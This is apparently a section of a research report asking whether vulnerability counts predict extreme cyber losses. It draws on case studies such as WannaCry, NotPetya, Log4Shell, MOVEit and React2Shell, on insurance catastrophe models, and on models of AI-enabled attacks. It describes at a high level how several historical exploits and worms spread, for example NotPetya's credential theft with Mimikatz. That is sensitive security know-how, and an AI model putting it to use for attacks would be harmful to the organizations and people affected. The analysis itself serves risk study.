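Scans can miscount by much more when the flawed code is harder to detect. React2Shell, which became public on December 3, 2025, is a flaw in React Server Components, a set of tools for building websites. CyberInsider's *React2Shell exploitation explodes as botnets now join the fray* reports that the count of vulnerable systems fell from 77,000 to 29,000 by that Sunday. On Monday, the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for security problems, used an improved method and found the flawed code at more than 165,000 internet addresses and 644,000 domains, according to Cybersecurity News' *Over 644,000 Domains Exposed to Critical React Server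 Components Vulnerability*. Anyone relying on the weekend's figures would have thought the danger was passing. Counting domains instead of addresses also makes the total about four times as large, because one address can host many websites.

Internet scans miss some systems entirely. Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* includes a 2026 case in which the foundation found only 19 vulnerable Sentry appliances but warned that there were probably more, because many block scanners by default. Scanners also cannot reach computers behind a company's firewall, although an intruder who gets inside can attack them. A scanner may also identify a program without being able to tell whether it has the fix. Censys, a company that scans the internet, gives this warning about its own figures in *MOVEit*, its analysis of who runs the file-transfer program of that name.

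Installed copies are harder to count than exposed ones, because most programs contain code from other projects. Dependency data, which records the outside code in each program, can help where it exists. Some software makers supply it as a "software bill of materials", a list of a product's components. But many products come without one, and the lists can also make a flaw's reach look too large. Bitsight's *CVE-2025-55182* says that 66% of the "global digital supply" uses React, but React2Shell affects only sites that use React's newer server features. Similarly, a curl flaw may affect only a small share of curl's thirty billion installations, because it may be in a feature that few of them use.

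There is no standard measure of how important an affected system is. Censys looked at who ran MOVEit and found that about 31% of the servers belonged to financial companies and 16% to healthcare organizations, and that 29% of the companies had more than 10,000 employees. For other systems, function is a better guide. Shadowserver's press page also mentions just over 900 exposed gauges in the United States that monitor fuel and chemical tanks. That is very few by internet standards, but interfering with one could endanger people nearby.

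### How slowly organizations patch

The unpatched share falls over time, so researchers plot it as a curve. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes data that the security company Qualys supplied for Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. The data cover more than a billion cases in which a machine had a flaw from CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. In 2025, 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million, had no prospect of closing soon. CISA's new deadlines give federal agencies at most 14 days to fix these flaws.

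Abbasi concludes that companies have reached a limit on how fast people can patch, but the figures support only the weaker conclusion that companies did worse in 2025 than in 2024 and better than in 2022. In 2022, Qualys recorded 68.7 million cases, of which companies closed about 38 million within 28 days, leaving 31 million (45%) open. In 2025, they closed about 343 million of 527 million, a ninefold increase that slightly exceeded the growth in the workload. Some of the growth may come from Qualys gaining customers. Qualys sells automated patching, so it benefits if customers believe that manual patching has failed.

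The decline since 2024 suggests how the number of flaws could matter. The workload grew by 78% that year, while the number of cases closed within 28 days grew by about 59%. If AI finds more flaws than patching teams can handle, each flaw may stay open on more machines, including the flaws that attackers already use. A larger total would then increase reach even if nobody attacked the new flaws. The 2025 figures can't show whether this has happened, because they predate Mythos Preview. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, vulnerabilities have overtaken stolen passwords as attackers' most common way in, and Verizon's researchers attribute this more to slow patching than to attackers' use of AI.

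Published patching times vary with the measurement method. Abbasi gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it. Tenable's *How much cyber risk does AI create for organizations?* quotes a median of 43 days from the same Verizon report, up from 32 a year earlier. The longer figure probably measures how long an organization takes to finish fixing a flaw everywhere. A company with 1,000 copies of a program might fix most of them in nine days but need 43 to reach the last one, which may be the only one an attacker needs.

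Old flaws can remain unpatched for years. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanning, recently found 3,569 organizations still exposed to Log4Shell, a flaw from 2021, and 1,430 still exposed to the flaw that the WannaCry worm used in 2017. An organization counts as exposed if it has even one unpatched machine, so these figures are a poor guide to the number of exposed machines. They also cover only organizations that pay for a scanner, and others probably patch more slowly.

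### WannaCry, NotPetya and the worm that never came

On May 12, 2017, WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It was both ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, and a worm, which copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. It spread using EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The US National Security Agency had developed EternalBlue, and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April. Microsoft had released a patch in March, 59 days before the attack. The NVD scored the flaw 8.1, which is high but not critical, because it judged the attack complex.

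The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, found that the worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England's National Health Service. The worm locked devices at 34 of these, and most of the other 46 shut down systems as a precaution or otherwise lost access to them. The service canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five areas had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the patch. The owners had received warnings to do so in March and April. Properly managed internet firewalls would have protected even the unpatched machines.

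Luck limited the damage. WannaCry tried to contact a certain web domain before locking a computer and stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher activated this "kill switch" on the first evening. The health service did not know what the attack had cost when the National Audit Office investigated, but the government later estimated £92 million. The risk-modeling firm Cyence roughly estimated the worldwide loss at $4 billion.

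NotPetya followed on June 27, 105 days after the patch, and also used EternalBlue. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how Russian military intelligence built it to cripple Ukrainian organizations. The attackers first planted a hidden entry point, or backdoor, in accounting software that Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. The worm spread to foreign companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. It looked like ransomware, but its makers could not unlock the files even if a victim paid.

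NotPetya also broke into patched computers. After infecting an unpatched machine, it used a tool called Mimikatz to collect administrators' passwords from memory, then used those passwords to log in to other machines. On a network of 1,000 computers with 990 patched, it could have infected nearly all of them. Multiplying 1,000 by the unpatched share would have given only 10 systems at risk, so this method can badly underestimate a worm's reach.

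Crosignani and colleagues list costs reported by eight large companies, totaling about $1.8 billion. The drug maker Merck lost $670 million and could not fill orders for some vaccines. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The advertising company WPP lost only $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully integrated. The researchers compared the profits of these companies' customers with those of similar firms and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. A system's importance therefore also depends on who relies on its owner, which internet scans cannot measure. Reuters (2018) reported that the White House put the worldwide damage only at "billions of dollars".

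In May 2019, two years after WannaCry, Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Many experts expected it to lead to another WannaCry. Its severity score was 9.8 out of 10, and Microsoft warned that a worm could use it. The company even released patches for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting. Later that month, the security researcher Robert Graham scanned the internet and found almost a million vulnerable machines.

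No such worm appeared. Serious attacks began only in November, when somebody used BlueKeep to install cryptocurrency-mining software on victims' machines. The attacks drew attention because the exploit kept crashing decoy computers that researchers had put online. BlueKeep was hard to exploit reliably, and attackers had no leaked government tool like EternalBlue to use on it. The warnings may also have helped, though the number of exposed machines fell slowly.

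If the main obstacle to mass exploitation of BlueKeep was the skill needed to write a reliable exploit, a model such as Mythos Preview might remove that obstacle in 2026, leaving the owners of a million machines days to patch instead of months. The model has already written a V8 exploit more reliable than the published ones written by humans.

### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

Heartbleed scored only 5.0 under the version of CVSS in use at the time, but Durumeric and colleagues estimate that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100. In recorded traffic from four networks, they found no attacks from before the flaw became public, but they saw attempts from almost 700 sources afterward, the first within 24 hours.

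Confirmed losses from Heartbleed were small for a flaw with its reach. In the worst Bitcoin theft that the researchers describe, 12 customers of an exchange lost about $6,500 and got it back. A more serious theft took 4.5 million patient records from the US hospital chain Community Health Systems. The security firm TrustedSec attributed that theft to Heartbleed. Other thefts may have gone unnoticed, because reading a server's memory this way normally left no trace in its logs.

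Losses were probably modest partly because the owners of the most important sites patched first. Google had fixed its servers before the announcement. Only five of the top 100 sites were still vulnerable after 22 hours, and none of the top 500 after 48. Two months later, 3.1% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable, but few of them had many visitors. When the most valuable systems are patched first, those still at risk are worth less than average, which the multiplication with average figures does not account for.

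The number of vulnerable servers also overstated how many people had to act, because ten networks, mostly hosting companies, held more than half of them. The vulnerable share of all encrypted servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% within a day, mainly because a few of those companies patched. Durumeric and colleagues later wrote to the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, and those who got a message were 47% more likely to patch. A vulnerability's reach can therefore sometimes shrink quickly with little effort.

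Patching a server did not always make it safe, because attackers might already have stolen its private key. The owner also needed a new key and a new certificate, the file that proves a site's identity. Among popular sites that were vulnerable after two days, 73% had the patch within a month, but only 10% had replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificate did not protect them.

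Log4Shell reached many more systems than Heartbleed. It was a flaw in Log4j, a free tool that Java programs use to record events. An attacker only had to get a program to record specially written text, for example by typing it into a login form. Log4j would then fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. The flaw's severity score was 10.0, the maximum. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an investigation by a US government panel, programmers had built Log4j into thousands of software packages, and the flaw potentially affected hundreds of millions of devices.

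No list of Log4j's users existed, so organizations had to search for Log4j in products they had bought. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response, roughly a year's work for 16 people. News of the flaw leaked on December 9, 2021, a day before the fix was officially available. Five days after the leak, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit the flaw every second, although researchers scanning for it accounted for some of this traffic.

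Even so, the Cyber Safety Review Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, and by July 2022 it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. It called this "somewhat surprising" and warned that nobody collects complete data on such attacks. The huge emergency effort probably prevented some of them. Log4j was also hidden inside many different products, which made the flaw hard to fix but may have made it harder to exploit on a large scale. An attacker had to work out how to get the text recorded in each product, so a single ready-made attack would not work on all of them.

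### MOVEit's three thousand servers

MOVEit Transfer is a real program that does the same job as the invented Ferry. On May 27, 2023, the criminal group CL0P began using an unknown flaw in it, according to CISA's *CL0P Ransomware Gang Exploits MOVEit Vulnerability* (2023). The group installed a web shell (a hidden page that accepts an intruder's commands) and copied data from the program's databases. Progress Software, which makes MOVEit, disclosed the flaw and released a patch on May 31. CL0P had been using the flaw for four days by then, so even customers who patched immediately could already have lost data.

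The flaw affected millions of people through only a few thousand exposed servers. Censys' *MOVEit Transfer* (2023) counted just over 3,000 of these servers, falling to about 2,600 within a week as owners took them offline. TechTarget's *Clop MoveIt Transfer attacks affect over 2,000 organizations* reports that the security firm Emsisoft traced data theft to 2,095 organizations and 62 million people. That is about 20,000 people for every server in Censys' initial count, and Emsisoft's later tallies were higher.

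Many of the victims had never installed MOVEit. Colorado State University did not use it directly, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that six of its suppliers each exposed the university's data. A survey of the university's own computers would have shown no risk. Dependency data would not have helped either, because the university was connected to MOVEit through business contracts rather than shared code.

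CL0P had already exploited previously unknown flaws in two other file-transfer products, Accellion's in 2020 and 2021 and GoAnywhere in early 2023. Such programs gather valuable files from many organizations in one place, so a thief doesn't have to break into each organization separately. The number of installed copies is a poor guide to the danger when attackers choose software for the files it holds.

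### React2Shell's first four days

React2Shell had the maximum severity score of 10.0 and let an attacker take over a server with default settings by sending one web request. The maker of the affected software released a fix when it announced the flaw on December 3, 2025. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports attempts to exploit the flaw within hours. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reports that a working exploit was public by the afternoon of December 4, US Eastern time, and that CISA added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities on the morning of December 5.

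JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response center, reconstructs the attacks on one server. Someone installed a cryptocurrency miner on the afternoon of December 5, Japanese time, about eight hours before CISA listed the flaw. By the following evening, the server also had a backdoor and a remote-control tool, apparently from different groups. On December 7, another intruder replaced the website with a warning to patch, written in four languages. The owner learned of the break-in only that night, when a user of the site reported the warning. More than 100 internet addresses sent the server suspicious requests over those three days.

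CISA's new rules give federal agencies three days to fix an exposed flaw of this kind, even if no attack is known. For this server, a three-day deadline would have fallen on December 6, after the first miner had arrived. To prevent that, the owner would have had to patch within about two days, and probably sooner to be safe.

Fast exploitation had precedents. Attackers tried to exploit Heartbleed within a day of its publication in 2014, and scanning for Log4Shell surged within two hours of publication. React2Shell differed from BlueKeep more in the reliability of its public exploits than in speed. The exploits worked nearly every time, according to Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025).

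The known damage was modest given how easy the attack was. Microsoft saw React-based software on tens of thousands of devices, and attackers had compromised several hundred of them by mid-December. Most successful exploits came from red teams, testers whom companies hire to attack their own systems. Most of the real attackers installed cryptocurrency miners, which waste the victim's electricity and computing power. The same access would have let them steal or destroy everything on the server, so the loss depended largely on what they chose to do.

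GreyNoise's *NoiseLetter December 2025* (2025) gives a figure for the same campaign that looks far more alarming, more than 8.1 million attack sessions, but these came from 8,163 addresses, or about 1,000 sessions each. Sessions measure attackers' effort, which can include repeated attempts on the same patched server. VPN Central's *React2Shell attacks hit 766 Next.js hosts in 24 hours* reports that, months after the fix, Cisco Talos still saw attackers break into 766 servers in one day and steal passwords and cloud keys.

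### An outage without a vulnerability

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on customers' Windows computers. The software runs deep inside the operating system, so its failure crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The outage grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

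No attacker was involved, and the mistake did not add to the number of known vulnerabilities. The damage came from reach alone, because one company could change software on millions of important machines at the same moment. The mistake crashed over 40 times as many computers as WannaCry infected, and the total loss may have been as large or larger.

The same channels can carry attacks, as the backdoor in Ukraine's tax software showed. Defensive changes sent through them can also cause outages. Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025) describes how Cloudflare caused a widespread outage on December 5, 2025, when it changed its systems to protect customers from React2Shell.

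### Comparing the eight cases

The table lists the cases by date. The systems column gives the number of vulnerable machines for some cases and infected or crashed machines for others, because no single measure exists for all eight.

| Case | Flaws | Score at the time | Fix available before attacks | Spread by itself | Systems | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | 1 | 5.0 | Yes, by hours | No | 2.0 million vulnerable after two days | Little confirmed |
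| WannaCry, 2017 | 1 | 8.1 | Yes, by 59 days | Yes | Over 200,000 infected | About $4 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 1 main flaw, plus stolen passwords | 8.1 | Yes, by 105 days | Yes | 49,000 reinstalled at Maersk alone | About $9 billion for eight firms and their customers |
| BlueKeep, 2019 | 1 | 9.8 | Yes, by months | No | Almost 1 million vulnerable | Little |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | 1 main flaw, 4 related | 10.0 | No, a day late | No major worm | Hundreds of millions potentially affected | Unknown, attacks below predictions |
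| MOVEit, 2023 | 1 | 9.8 | No, four days late | No | About 3,000 exposed | Data of at least 62 million people |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 0 | None | Does not apply | No, sent by the company | 8.5 million crashed | $5.4 billion for large US companies |
| React2Shell, 2025 | 1 | 10.0 | Yes, by hours | No major worm | Over 165,000 addresses vulnerable | Unknown, several hundred machines in Microsoft's data |

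WannaCry, NotPetya, MOVEit and the CrowdStrike outage were the disasters. Including MOVEit is a judgment, because nobody has a reliable figure for its cost in dollars. The number of vulnerabilities does not distinguish these four from the other cases. The three attacks each relied on one main vulnerability, and the outage involved none.

Severity scores also fail to separate the three disastrous attacks from the other four cases. The flaws behind the disastrous attacks scored 8.1, 8.1 and 9.8, while the others scored 5.0, 9.8, 10.0 and 10.0. Patch timing doesn't separate them either, because a patch was available long before the two worms but came too late for MOVEit. The number of systems reached is misleading too, since Log4Shell and Heartbleed, both among the other four, reached far more machines than MOVEit did.

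Automatic spread looks more promising, because both worms were disasters and none of the four milder cases involved a worm of any size. But if two of the seven attacks were worms by chance, both would fall among the three disasters one time in seven (3/7 × 2/6). The two worms also used the same leaked exploit within seven weeks of each other, which makes them closer to one case than two. Worms don't always cause disasters, either. Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from 2008 onward, but its makers did little with them.

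The cases also differ in what the attackers could reach through each machine and in what they wanted. These differences aren't in the table, but they matter at least as much as the ones that are. MOVEit's servers held other organizations' files, and NotPetya stopped companies that many others depended on. NotPetya's makers set out to destroy data, while most of the known React2Shell attackers wanted free computing power. A scan can't detect either difference, and a better-equipped attacker with worse intentions might have turned one of the milder cases into a disaster.

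The cases are also a poor sample because all eight are famous. People remember a flaw if it caused great harm or if experts loudly predicted that it would. Thousands of other flaws in common software did no harm and made no headlines, and some of them probably had the same features as the disasters. A fair test would be to estimate the reach of a random sample of flaws in widely used software as each became public, then compare the estimates with later losses. Such early estimates can differ widely. For React2Shell, the published counts ranged from 29,000 to 165,000 within two days.

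## What is known about predicting extreme cyber losses

The seventh premise of the inference is that losses can reach catastrophic size, and they already have. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998, each of which hit many victims and cost more than $800 million in today's money. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), a slide deck that uses the same threshold, says that raising it to $1 billion would remove only two events.

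Not all of these losses came from software vulnerabilities. The list has four events from 2020 to 2024: the MOVEit thefts, the CrowdStrike outage, and attacks on Change Healthcare, which processes US medical payments, and CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers. The MOVEit thefts began with a vulnerability, but the attackers at Change Healthcare logged in with stolen credentials, and the CrowdStrike outage did not involve an attacker.

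The loss estimates are rough. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* puts total losses from cyber catastrophes between 1998 and 2024 at $326.4 billion, or $13.1 billion per event, although the four most recent events averaged about $1.4 billion. About 82% of the losses date from 1998 to 2004, when fast-spreading worms such as ILOVEYOU and MyDoom were common, and according to the slides, estimates for the early years are debatable. Estimates for recent events also conflict. Johansmeyer's figure for the CrowdStrike outage is $1.7 billion, less than a third of Parametrix's estimate for large US companies alone.

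Loss figures also depend on which events are included. The Loop's *Surprising stats* explains that Johansmeyer left out the $1.4 billion breach of the credit bureau Equifax because it hit a single company. Johansmeyer also discloses having led PCS, a firm that calculates insurance losses from catastrophes, until May 2023.

### When the average has no limit

Cyber losses are heavy-tailed, which means that a few events make up most of the total. Researchers often describe such losses with a power law:

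- Chance that a loss exceeds x = (m ÷ x)^a, where m is the smallest loss the law covers and a is the tail index

A lower tail index means a heavier tail. Losses above $10 billion are 100 times rarer than losses above $1 billion if the index is 2, but only 5.5 times rarer if it is 0.74. At 0.74, each tenfold range of losses adds about 1.8 times as much to the average as the range below it (10 ÷ 5.5). If the index is 1 or below, the average is infinite unless something limits the size of a loss.

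Losses cannot exceed the world's total wealth, but the average loss in a model depends mostly on where the modeler sets that limit. An average of past losses will probably be too low until the first enormous loss occurs, and the number of incidents in a year is a weak predictor of how large the largest one will be.

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two earlier studies that estimated a tail index of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, also found an index below 1. They started with 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, but only 3,792 had a known loss and enough information about the company. Those 3,792 may be unrepresentative because companies often don't disclose losses. Even modest disagreements about the index greatly change how often extreme losses are expected. A loss 100 times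 larger is about 16 times rarer if the index is 0.6, but 100 times rarer if it is 1.

### Learning from smaller disasters

Twenty-four catastrophes are too few to fit a curve reliably. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) therefore studied smaller events that also hit several organizations at once. They had an AI model read insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and group those with a common cause. This produced more than 150 events from over 5,000 claims.

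Claims record what an insurer owes, which can be far less than the total loss, so the researchers measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from that year. Three of the four known catastrophes ranked in the top three and the fourth, CDK Global, ranked seventh, so the number of victims is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for loss.

A power law with a tail index of 0.74 fit the data. So did a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually thins out faster. The two curves are hard to tell apart over the range of the data but give very different chances of an event 100 times larger. Henderson and colleagues used the power law because they wanted a worst case. They fitted it to 10,000 random resamplings of the data, with these results:

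| Size compared with MOVEit | Average time between events | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | 206 years | 621 years |
| 1,000 times | 906 years | 4,486 years |

If MOVEit cost $2 billion, the third row implies a $200 billion loss about once every 206 years. The researchers find this reassuring because five natural disasters have each cost over $100 billion in the last 20 years. They ask "other carriers" to repeat the work, which suggests they work for an insurer. Insurers benefit if investors consider cyber risk manageable.

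The 206-year average also makes the risk look smaller than it is. If half of the fitted curves put such an event at once in 20 years and half at once in 392, the average wait would be 206 years, but the average yearly chance would be (5% + 0.26%) ÷ 2, or about one in 38. The actual fits varied even more widely.

Johansmeyer's list also casts doubt on the power law, which implies one event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years. If MOVEit's losses were $1 billion, the list has nine such events in 28 years. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the losses came before 2005, and that only one event since then was ten times as large as CrowdStrike's $1.7 billion. That is closer to the prediction, but they chose the later period and the higher threshold after seeing the mismatch.

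### Two years with the same count

Two years can have identical vulnerability statistics but very different losses. In a hypothetical example, attackers exploit 500 flaws each year, with an average severity score of 8.0. In Year A, each flaw leads to a separate incident. In Year B, one of the flaws is in a program that 20,000 companies use, and an attack on it halts operations at all of them.

| | Year A | Year B |
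|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 500 | 500 |
| Average severity | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Separate incidents | 500 × $2 million = $1 billion | 499 × $2 million = $998 million |
| Shared failure | None | 20,000 × $1 million = $20 billion |
| Largest single event | $2 million | $20 billion |

Year A's total is large, but none of its events is close to a catastrophe.

### How insurers model a shared failure

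Insurers call this problem accumulation: one cause produces claims from many customers at once. Modelers first estimate which customers depend on the same software or cloud provider, then how long a failure would last. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, divide a cloud outage into the time the service is down (T), the time before a customer's backup plan starts (U), and the time the customer needs to recover once service returns (V). If the backup starts during the outage and reduces the daily loss to a fraction b, then:

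- Loss = daily loss × [U + b × (T − U) + b × V ÷ 2]

The last term is halved because losses fall steadily to zero during recovery. Lopez and Nkameni use a rough rule from a 2018 report by the insurance market Lloyd's that a day without service costs 1/365 of yearly revenue. A company with yearly revenue of $365 million would lose $1 million a day. If the outage lasts four days, the backup starts after one day and cuts daily losses to 40%, and recovery then takes two days, the total loss is 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 1, or $2.6 million. Without a backup, it would be $5 million.

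Suppose an insurer has 1,000 such customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of an outage. If the outages are independent, about ten customers claim in a typical year, for a total of $26 million, and more than 20 claim in fewer than one year in 500. If all 1,000 use the same provider and it fails once a century, the average is still $26 million a year, but the year it fails costs $2.6 billion. Lopez and Nkameni advise insurers to limit how much of their business depends on any one provider.

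The speed of a worm also makes losses hard to predict. If it doubles its infections every half hour, one infected machine becomes about 1,000 in five hours and a million in ten. While the worm still has machines to infect, a five-hour difference in how quickly companies disconnect their networks could change the loss a thousandfold. Some companies shut down their computers as news of NotPetya spread, but nobody knows how many would react in time to a faster attack. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* warns that loss estimates can vary tenfold depending on assumptions, such as those about recovery.

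Attacker intent is the hardest part to model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that past incidents are a biased guide because most attackers want money, while the worst losses would come from those who want to do harm. Suppose there is a 2% yearly chance that a destructive attack on shared infrastructure costs $200 billion, and losses otherwise never exceed $5 billion. The average loss in the worst 1% of years is then $200 billion, and more data on ordinary crime would not improve that estimate.

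The paper proves this mathematically, but the result follows almost directly from its assumption that profit-seekers can never cause the largest losses. The MOVEit thieves wanted money and still caused a catastrophe, and the CrowdStrike outage was an accident. The argument is still a good reason to doubt forecasts that use only insurance claims, including the 206-year estimate.

### Published scenarios and the response to Mythos

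Lloyd's (2023) worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model an attack on a major payment system. In this scenario, the world economy loses $3.5 trillion in output over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. According to Lloyd's *Economic impact*, the model accounts for each country's online commerce and the productivity of its financial sector.

The $3.5 trillion figure is a weighted average of the losses at three levels of severity. *Cyberattack on major payment system could cause $3.5T loss, Lloyd's says* (PropertyCasualty360, 2023) gives the range as $2.6 trillion to $16 trillion, while *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack* (Infosecurity Magazine) gives $2.2 trillion for the mildest case. For the average to be $3.5 trillion, the most extreme case can have a weight of no more than about 9%, even if the mildest case is $2.2 trillion.

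These figures assume the attack happens, so they don't show how likely it is. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* quotes Lloyd's as acknowledging that such attacks "have never been seen". Henderson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Martin Eling, Mauro Elvedi and Greg Falco that modeled six extreme scenarios and found losses of $0.7 billion to $35 billion, at most a hundredth of the Lloyd's average.

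Few modelers have published new catastrophe figures because of AI. CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models to insurers, responded to Mythos Preview in *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026). It called the AI model a good reason to review its assumptions about volatility, but based its odds on its existing settings. It gave a 25% chance that insurers' loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) would end a year at least 10 percentage points above plan, and a "low single-digits" chance that it would end 30 points above. CyberCube also reports that the US industry's ratio rose by an average of 30 points after ransomware spread in 2019, so a jump of that size has already happened once in a young market.

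CyberCube's catastrophe model already had a "High" frequency setting for times when attacks become easier or attackers less inhibited. CyberCube says both may now be true, but it does not say how much the setting raises the expected loss. Its *AI Demands New Approach to Cyber Underwriting* urged catastrophe modelers to begin including AI. The firm's later framework is a grid of six kinds of AI event and eleven types of insurance policy. Hinton (2026) reports in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* that CyberCube left every square blank for insurers to fill in. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?* suggests that actuaries consider revisiting the attack frequencies in their models, but it does not propose a number.

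Commercial interests influence what the industry says about both how much cover companies need and how much risk insurers can bear. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, says in *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* that some companies may need twice as much cover, which would mean more business for Swiss Re. Its research arm also says that the most extreme accumulated losses exceed what private companies can bear (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*), which supports a case for governments to take on the worst of the risk.

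Others have reasons to sound calm. The investment manager Man Group says existing cyber catastrophe bonds, which pay investors well unless a cyber catastrophe occurs, are structured to withstand turbulence from Claude Mythos (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). Jim Williamson, an insurer's chief executive, said that the media "tends to blow this stuff up" (Sclafane, 2026, *Mythos Myths*).

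Purchases are better evidence of what insurers believe. Insurance Business' *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?* reports that the insurer Beazley has bought more than $1 billion of protection against accumulated cyber losses, though it may have done so before Mythos. However, Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, found in October that cyber insurance was still getting cheaper, despite warnings from JPMorganChase's chief executive. Competition between insurers can lower prices even when risk is rising, so the fall is weak evidence that the risk is small.

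### What the models of AI-enabled attacks measure

The most detailed public attempt to put numbers on AI's contribution comes from the nonprofit SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to sabotage of large infrastructure. For each, they multiplied four factors:

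- Expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The number of known vulnerabilities is not one of the four inputs. It could matter only indirectly, for instance by raising the chance of success. The table shows where each input came from.

| Input | Source | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|
| The four factors without AI | Past cases, police and industry data, expert review | Partly measured, with little data on failed attacks |
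| AI models' skill | Scores on two security benchmarks | Measured |
| How that skill changes the four factors | Nine experts for one scenario, a language model playing five experts for the rest | Guessed |
| Better defenses in response to AI | Left out | Neither |
| Extreme losses | No separate model | Neither |

The third input largely determines the answer, and the human and simulated experts disagreed about it. The only scenario both groups assessed was ransomware attacks on small companies. For that scenario, the human experts expected AI to raise total risk far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The two groups agreed closely on probabilities but not on quantities such as the number of attackers.

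In two of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce expected harm. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off some of the baseline's highest values and lowered the average. A change in the modeled tail can therefore make AI appear to help defenders when it does not.

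The researchers advise against using their numbers for decisions and suggest modeling extreme losses separately. Their estimates also predate Mythos Preview. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), says the researchers rely on experts because historical data are scarce. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a similar mixture, taking some probabilities from test scores and defenders' response times and others from expert judgment. Such models help identify where experts disagree, but they can't show which expert is right.

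### Eight candidate predictors

No published study appears to have tested whether any of the common measures predicts later extreme losses. The table lists the reasons to expect a connection alongside the evidence so far.

| Measure | How it could lead to extreme loss | Evidence | Forecasting record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws | More chances that one is disastrous | Three of eight famous cases had one main flaw and one had none | None for losses |
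| Severity | More control over each machine | Did not separate disasters from milder cases | Weak for later attacks, none for losses |
| Exploit success | Removes the need for rare skills | Large gains on benchmarks | None for losses |
| EPSS or KEV | Shows that attackers will use, or have used, a flaw | Neither measures how widely | EPSS mixed for later attacks, none for losses |
| Reach | More victims, or more important ones | Largest events by victims included all four recent catastrophes | Predictions for BlueKeep and Log4Shell were too high |
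| Automatic spread | Attack outruns the response | WannaCry, NotPetya and the early worms | The predicted BlueKeep worm never came |
| Patch delay | More machines stay open | Mixed, since MOVEit's victims had no patch | None for losses |
| Attacker intent | Attackers destroy instead of stealing | NotPetya | None, and hard to observe beforehand |

Of these measures, the number of flaws has the weakest case as a predictor of extreme losses, because flaws differ so much in how dangerous they are. Even a complete list of software flaws would not have helped predict the early worms ILOVEYOU and MyDoom, which spread mainly by getting people to open email attachments.

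Reach and automatic spread have the clearest mechanisms for causing extreme losses, since both determine how many victims one attack can hit. But the table's evidence for reach is weaker than it looks, because Henderson and colleagues counted victims after each event. A forecast would need the number of potential victims, which was also large for Log4Shell.

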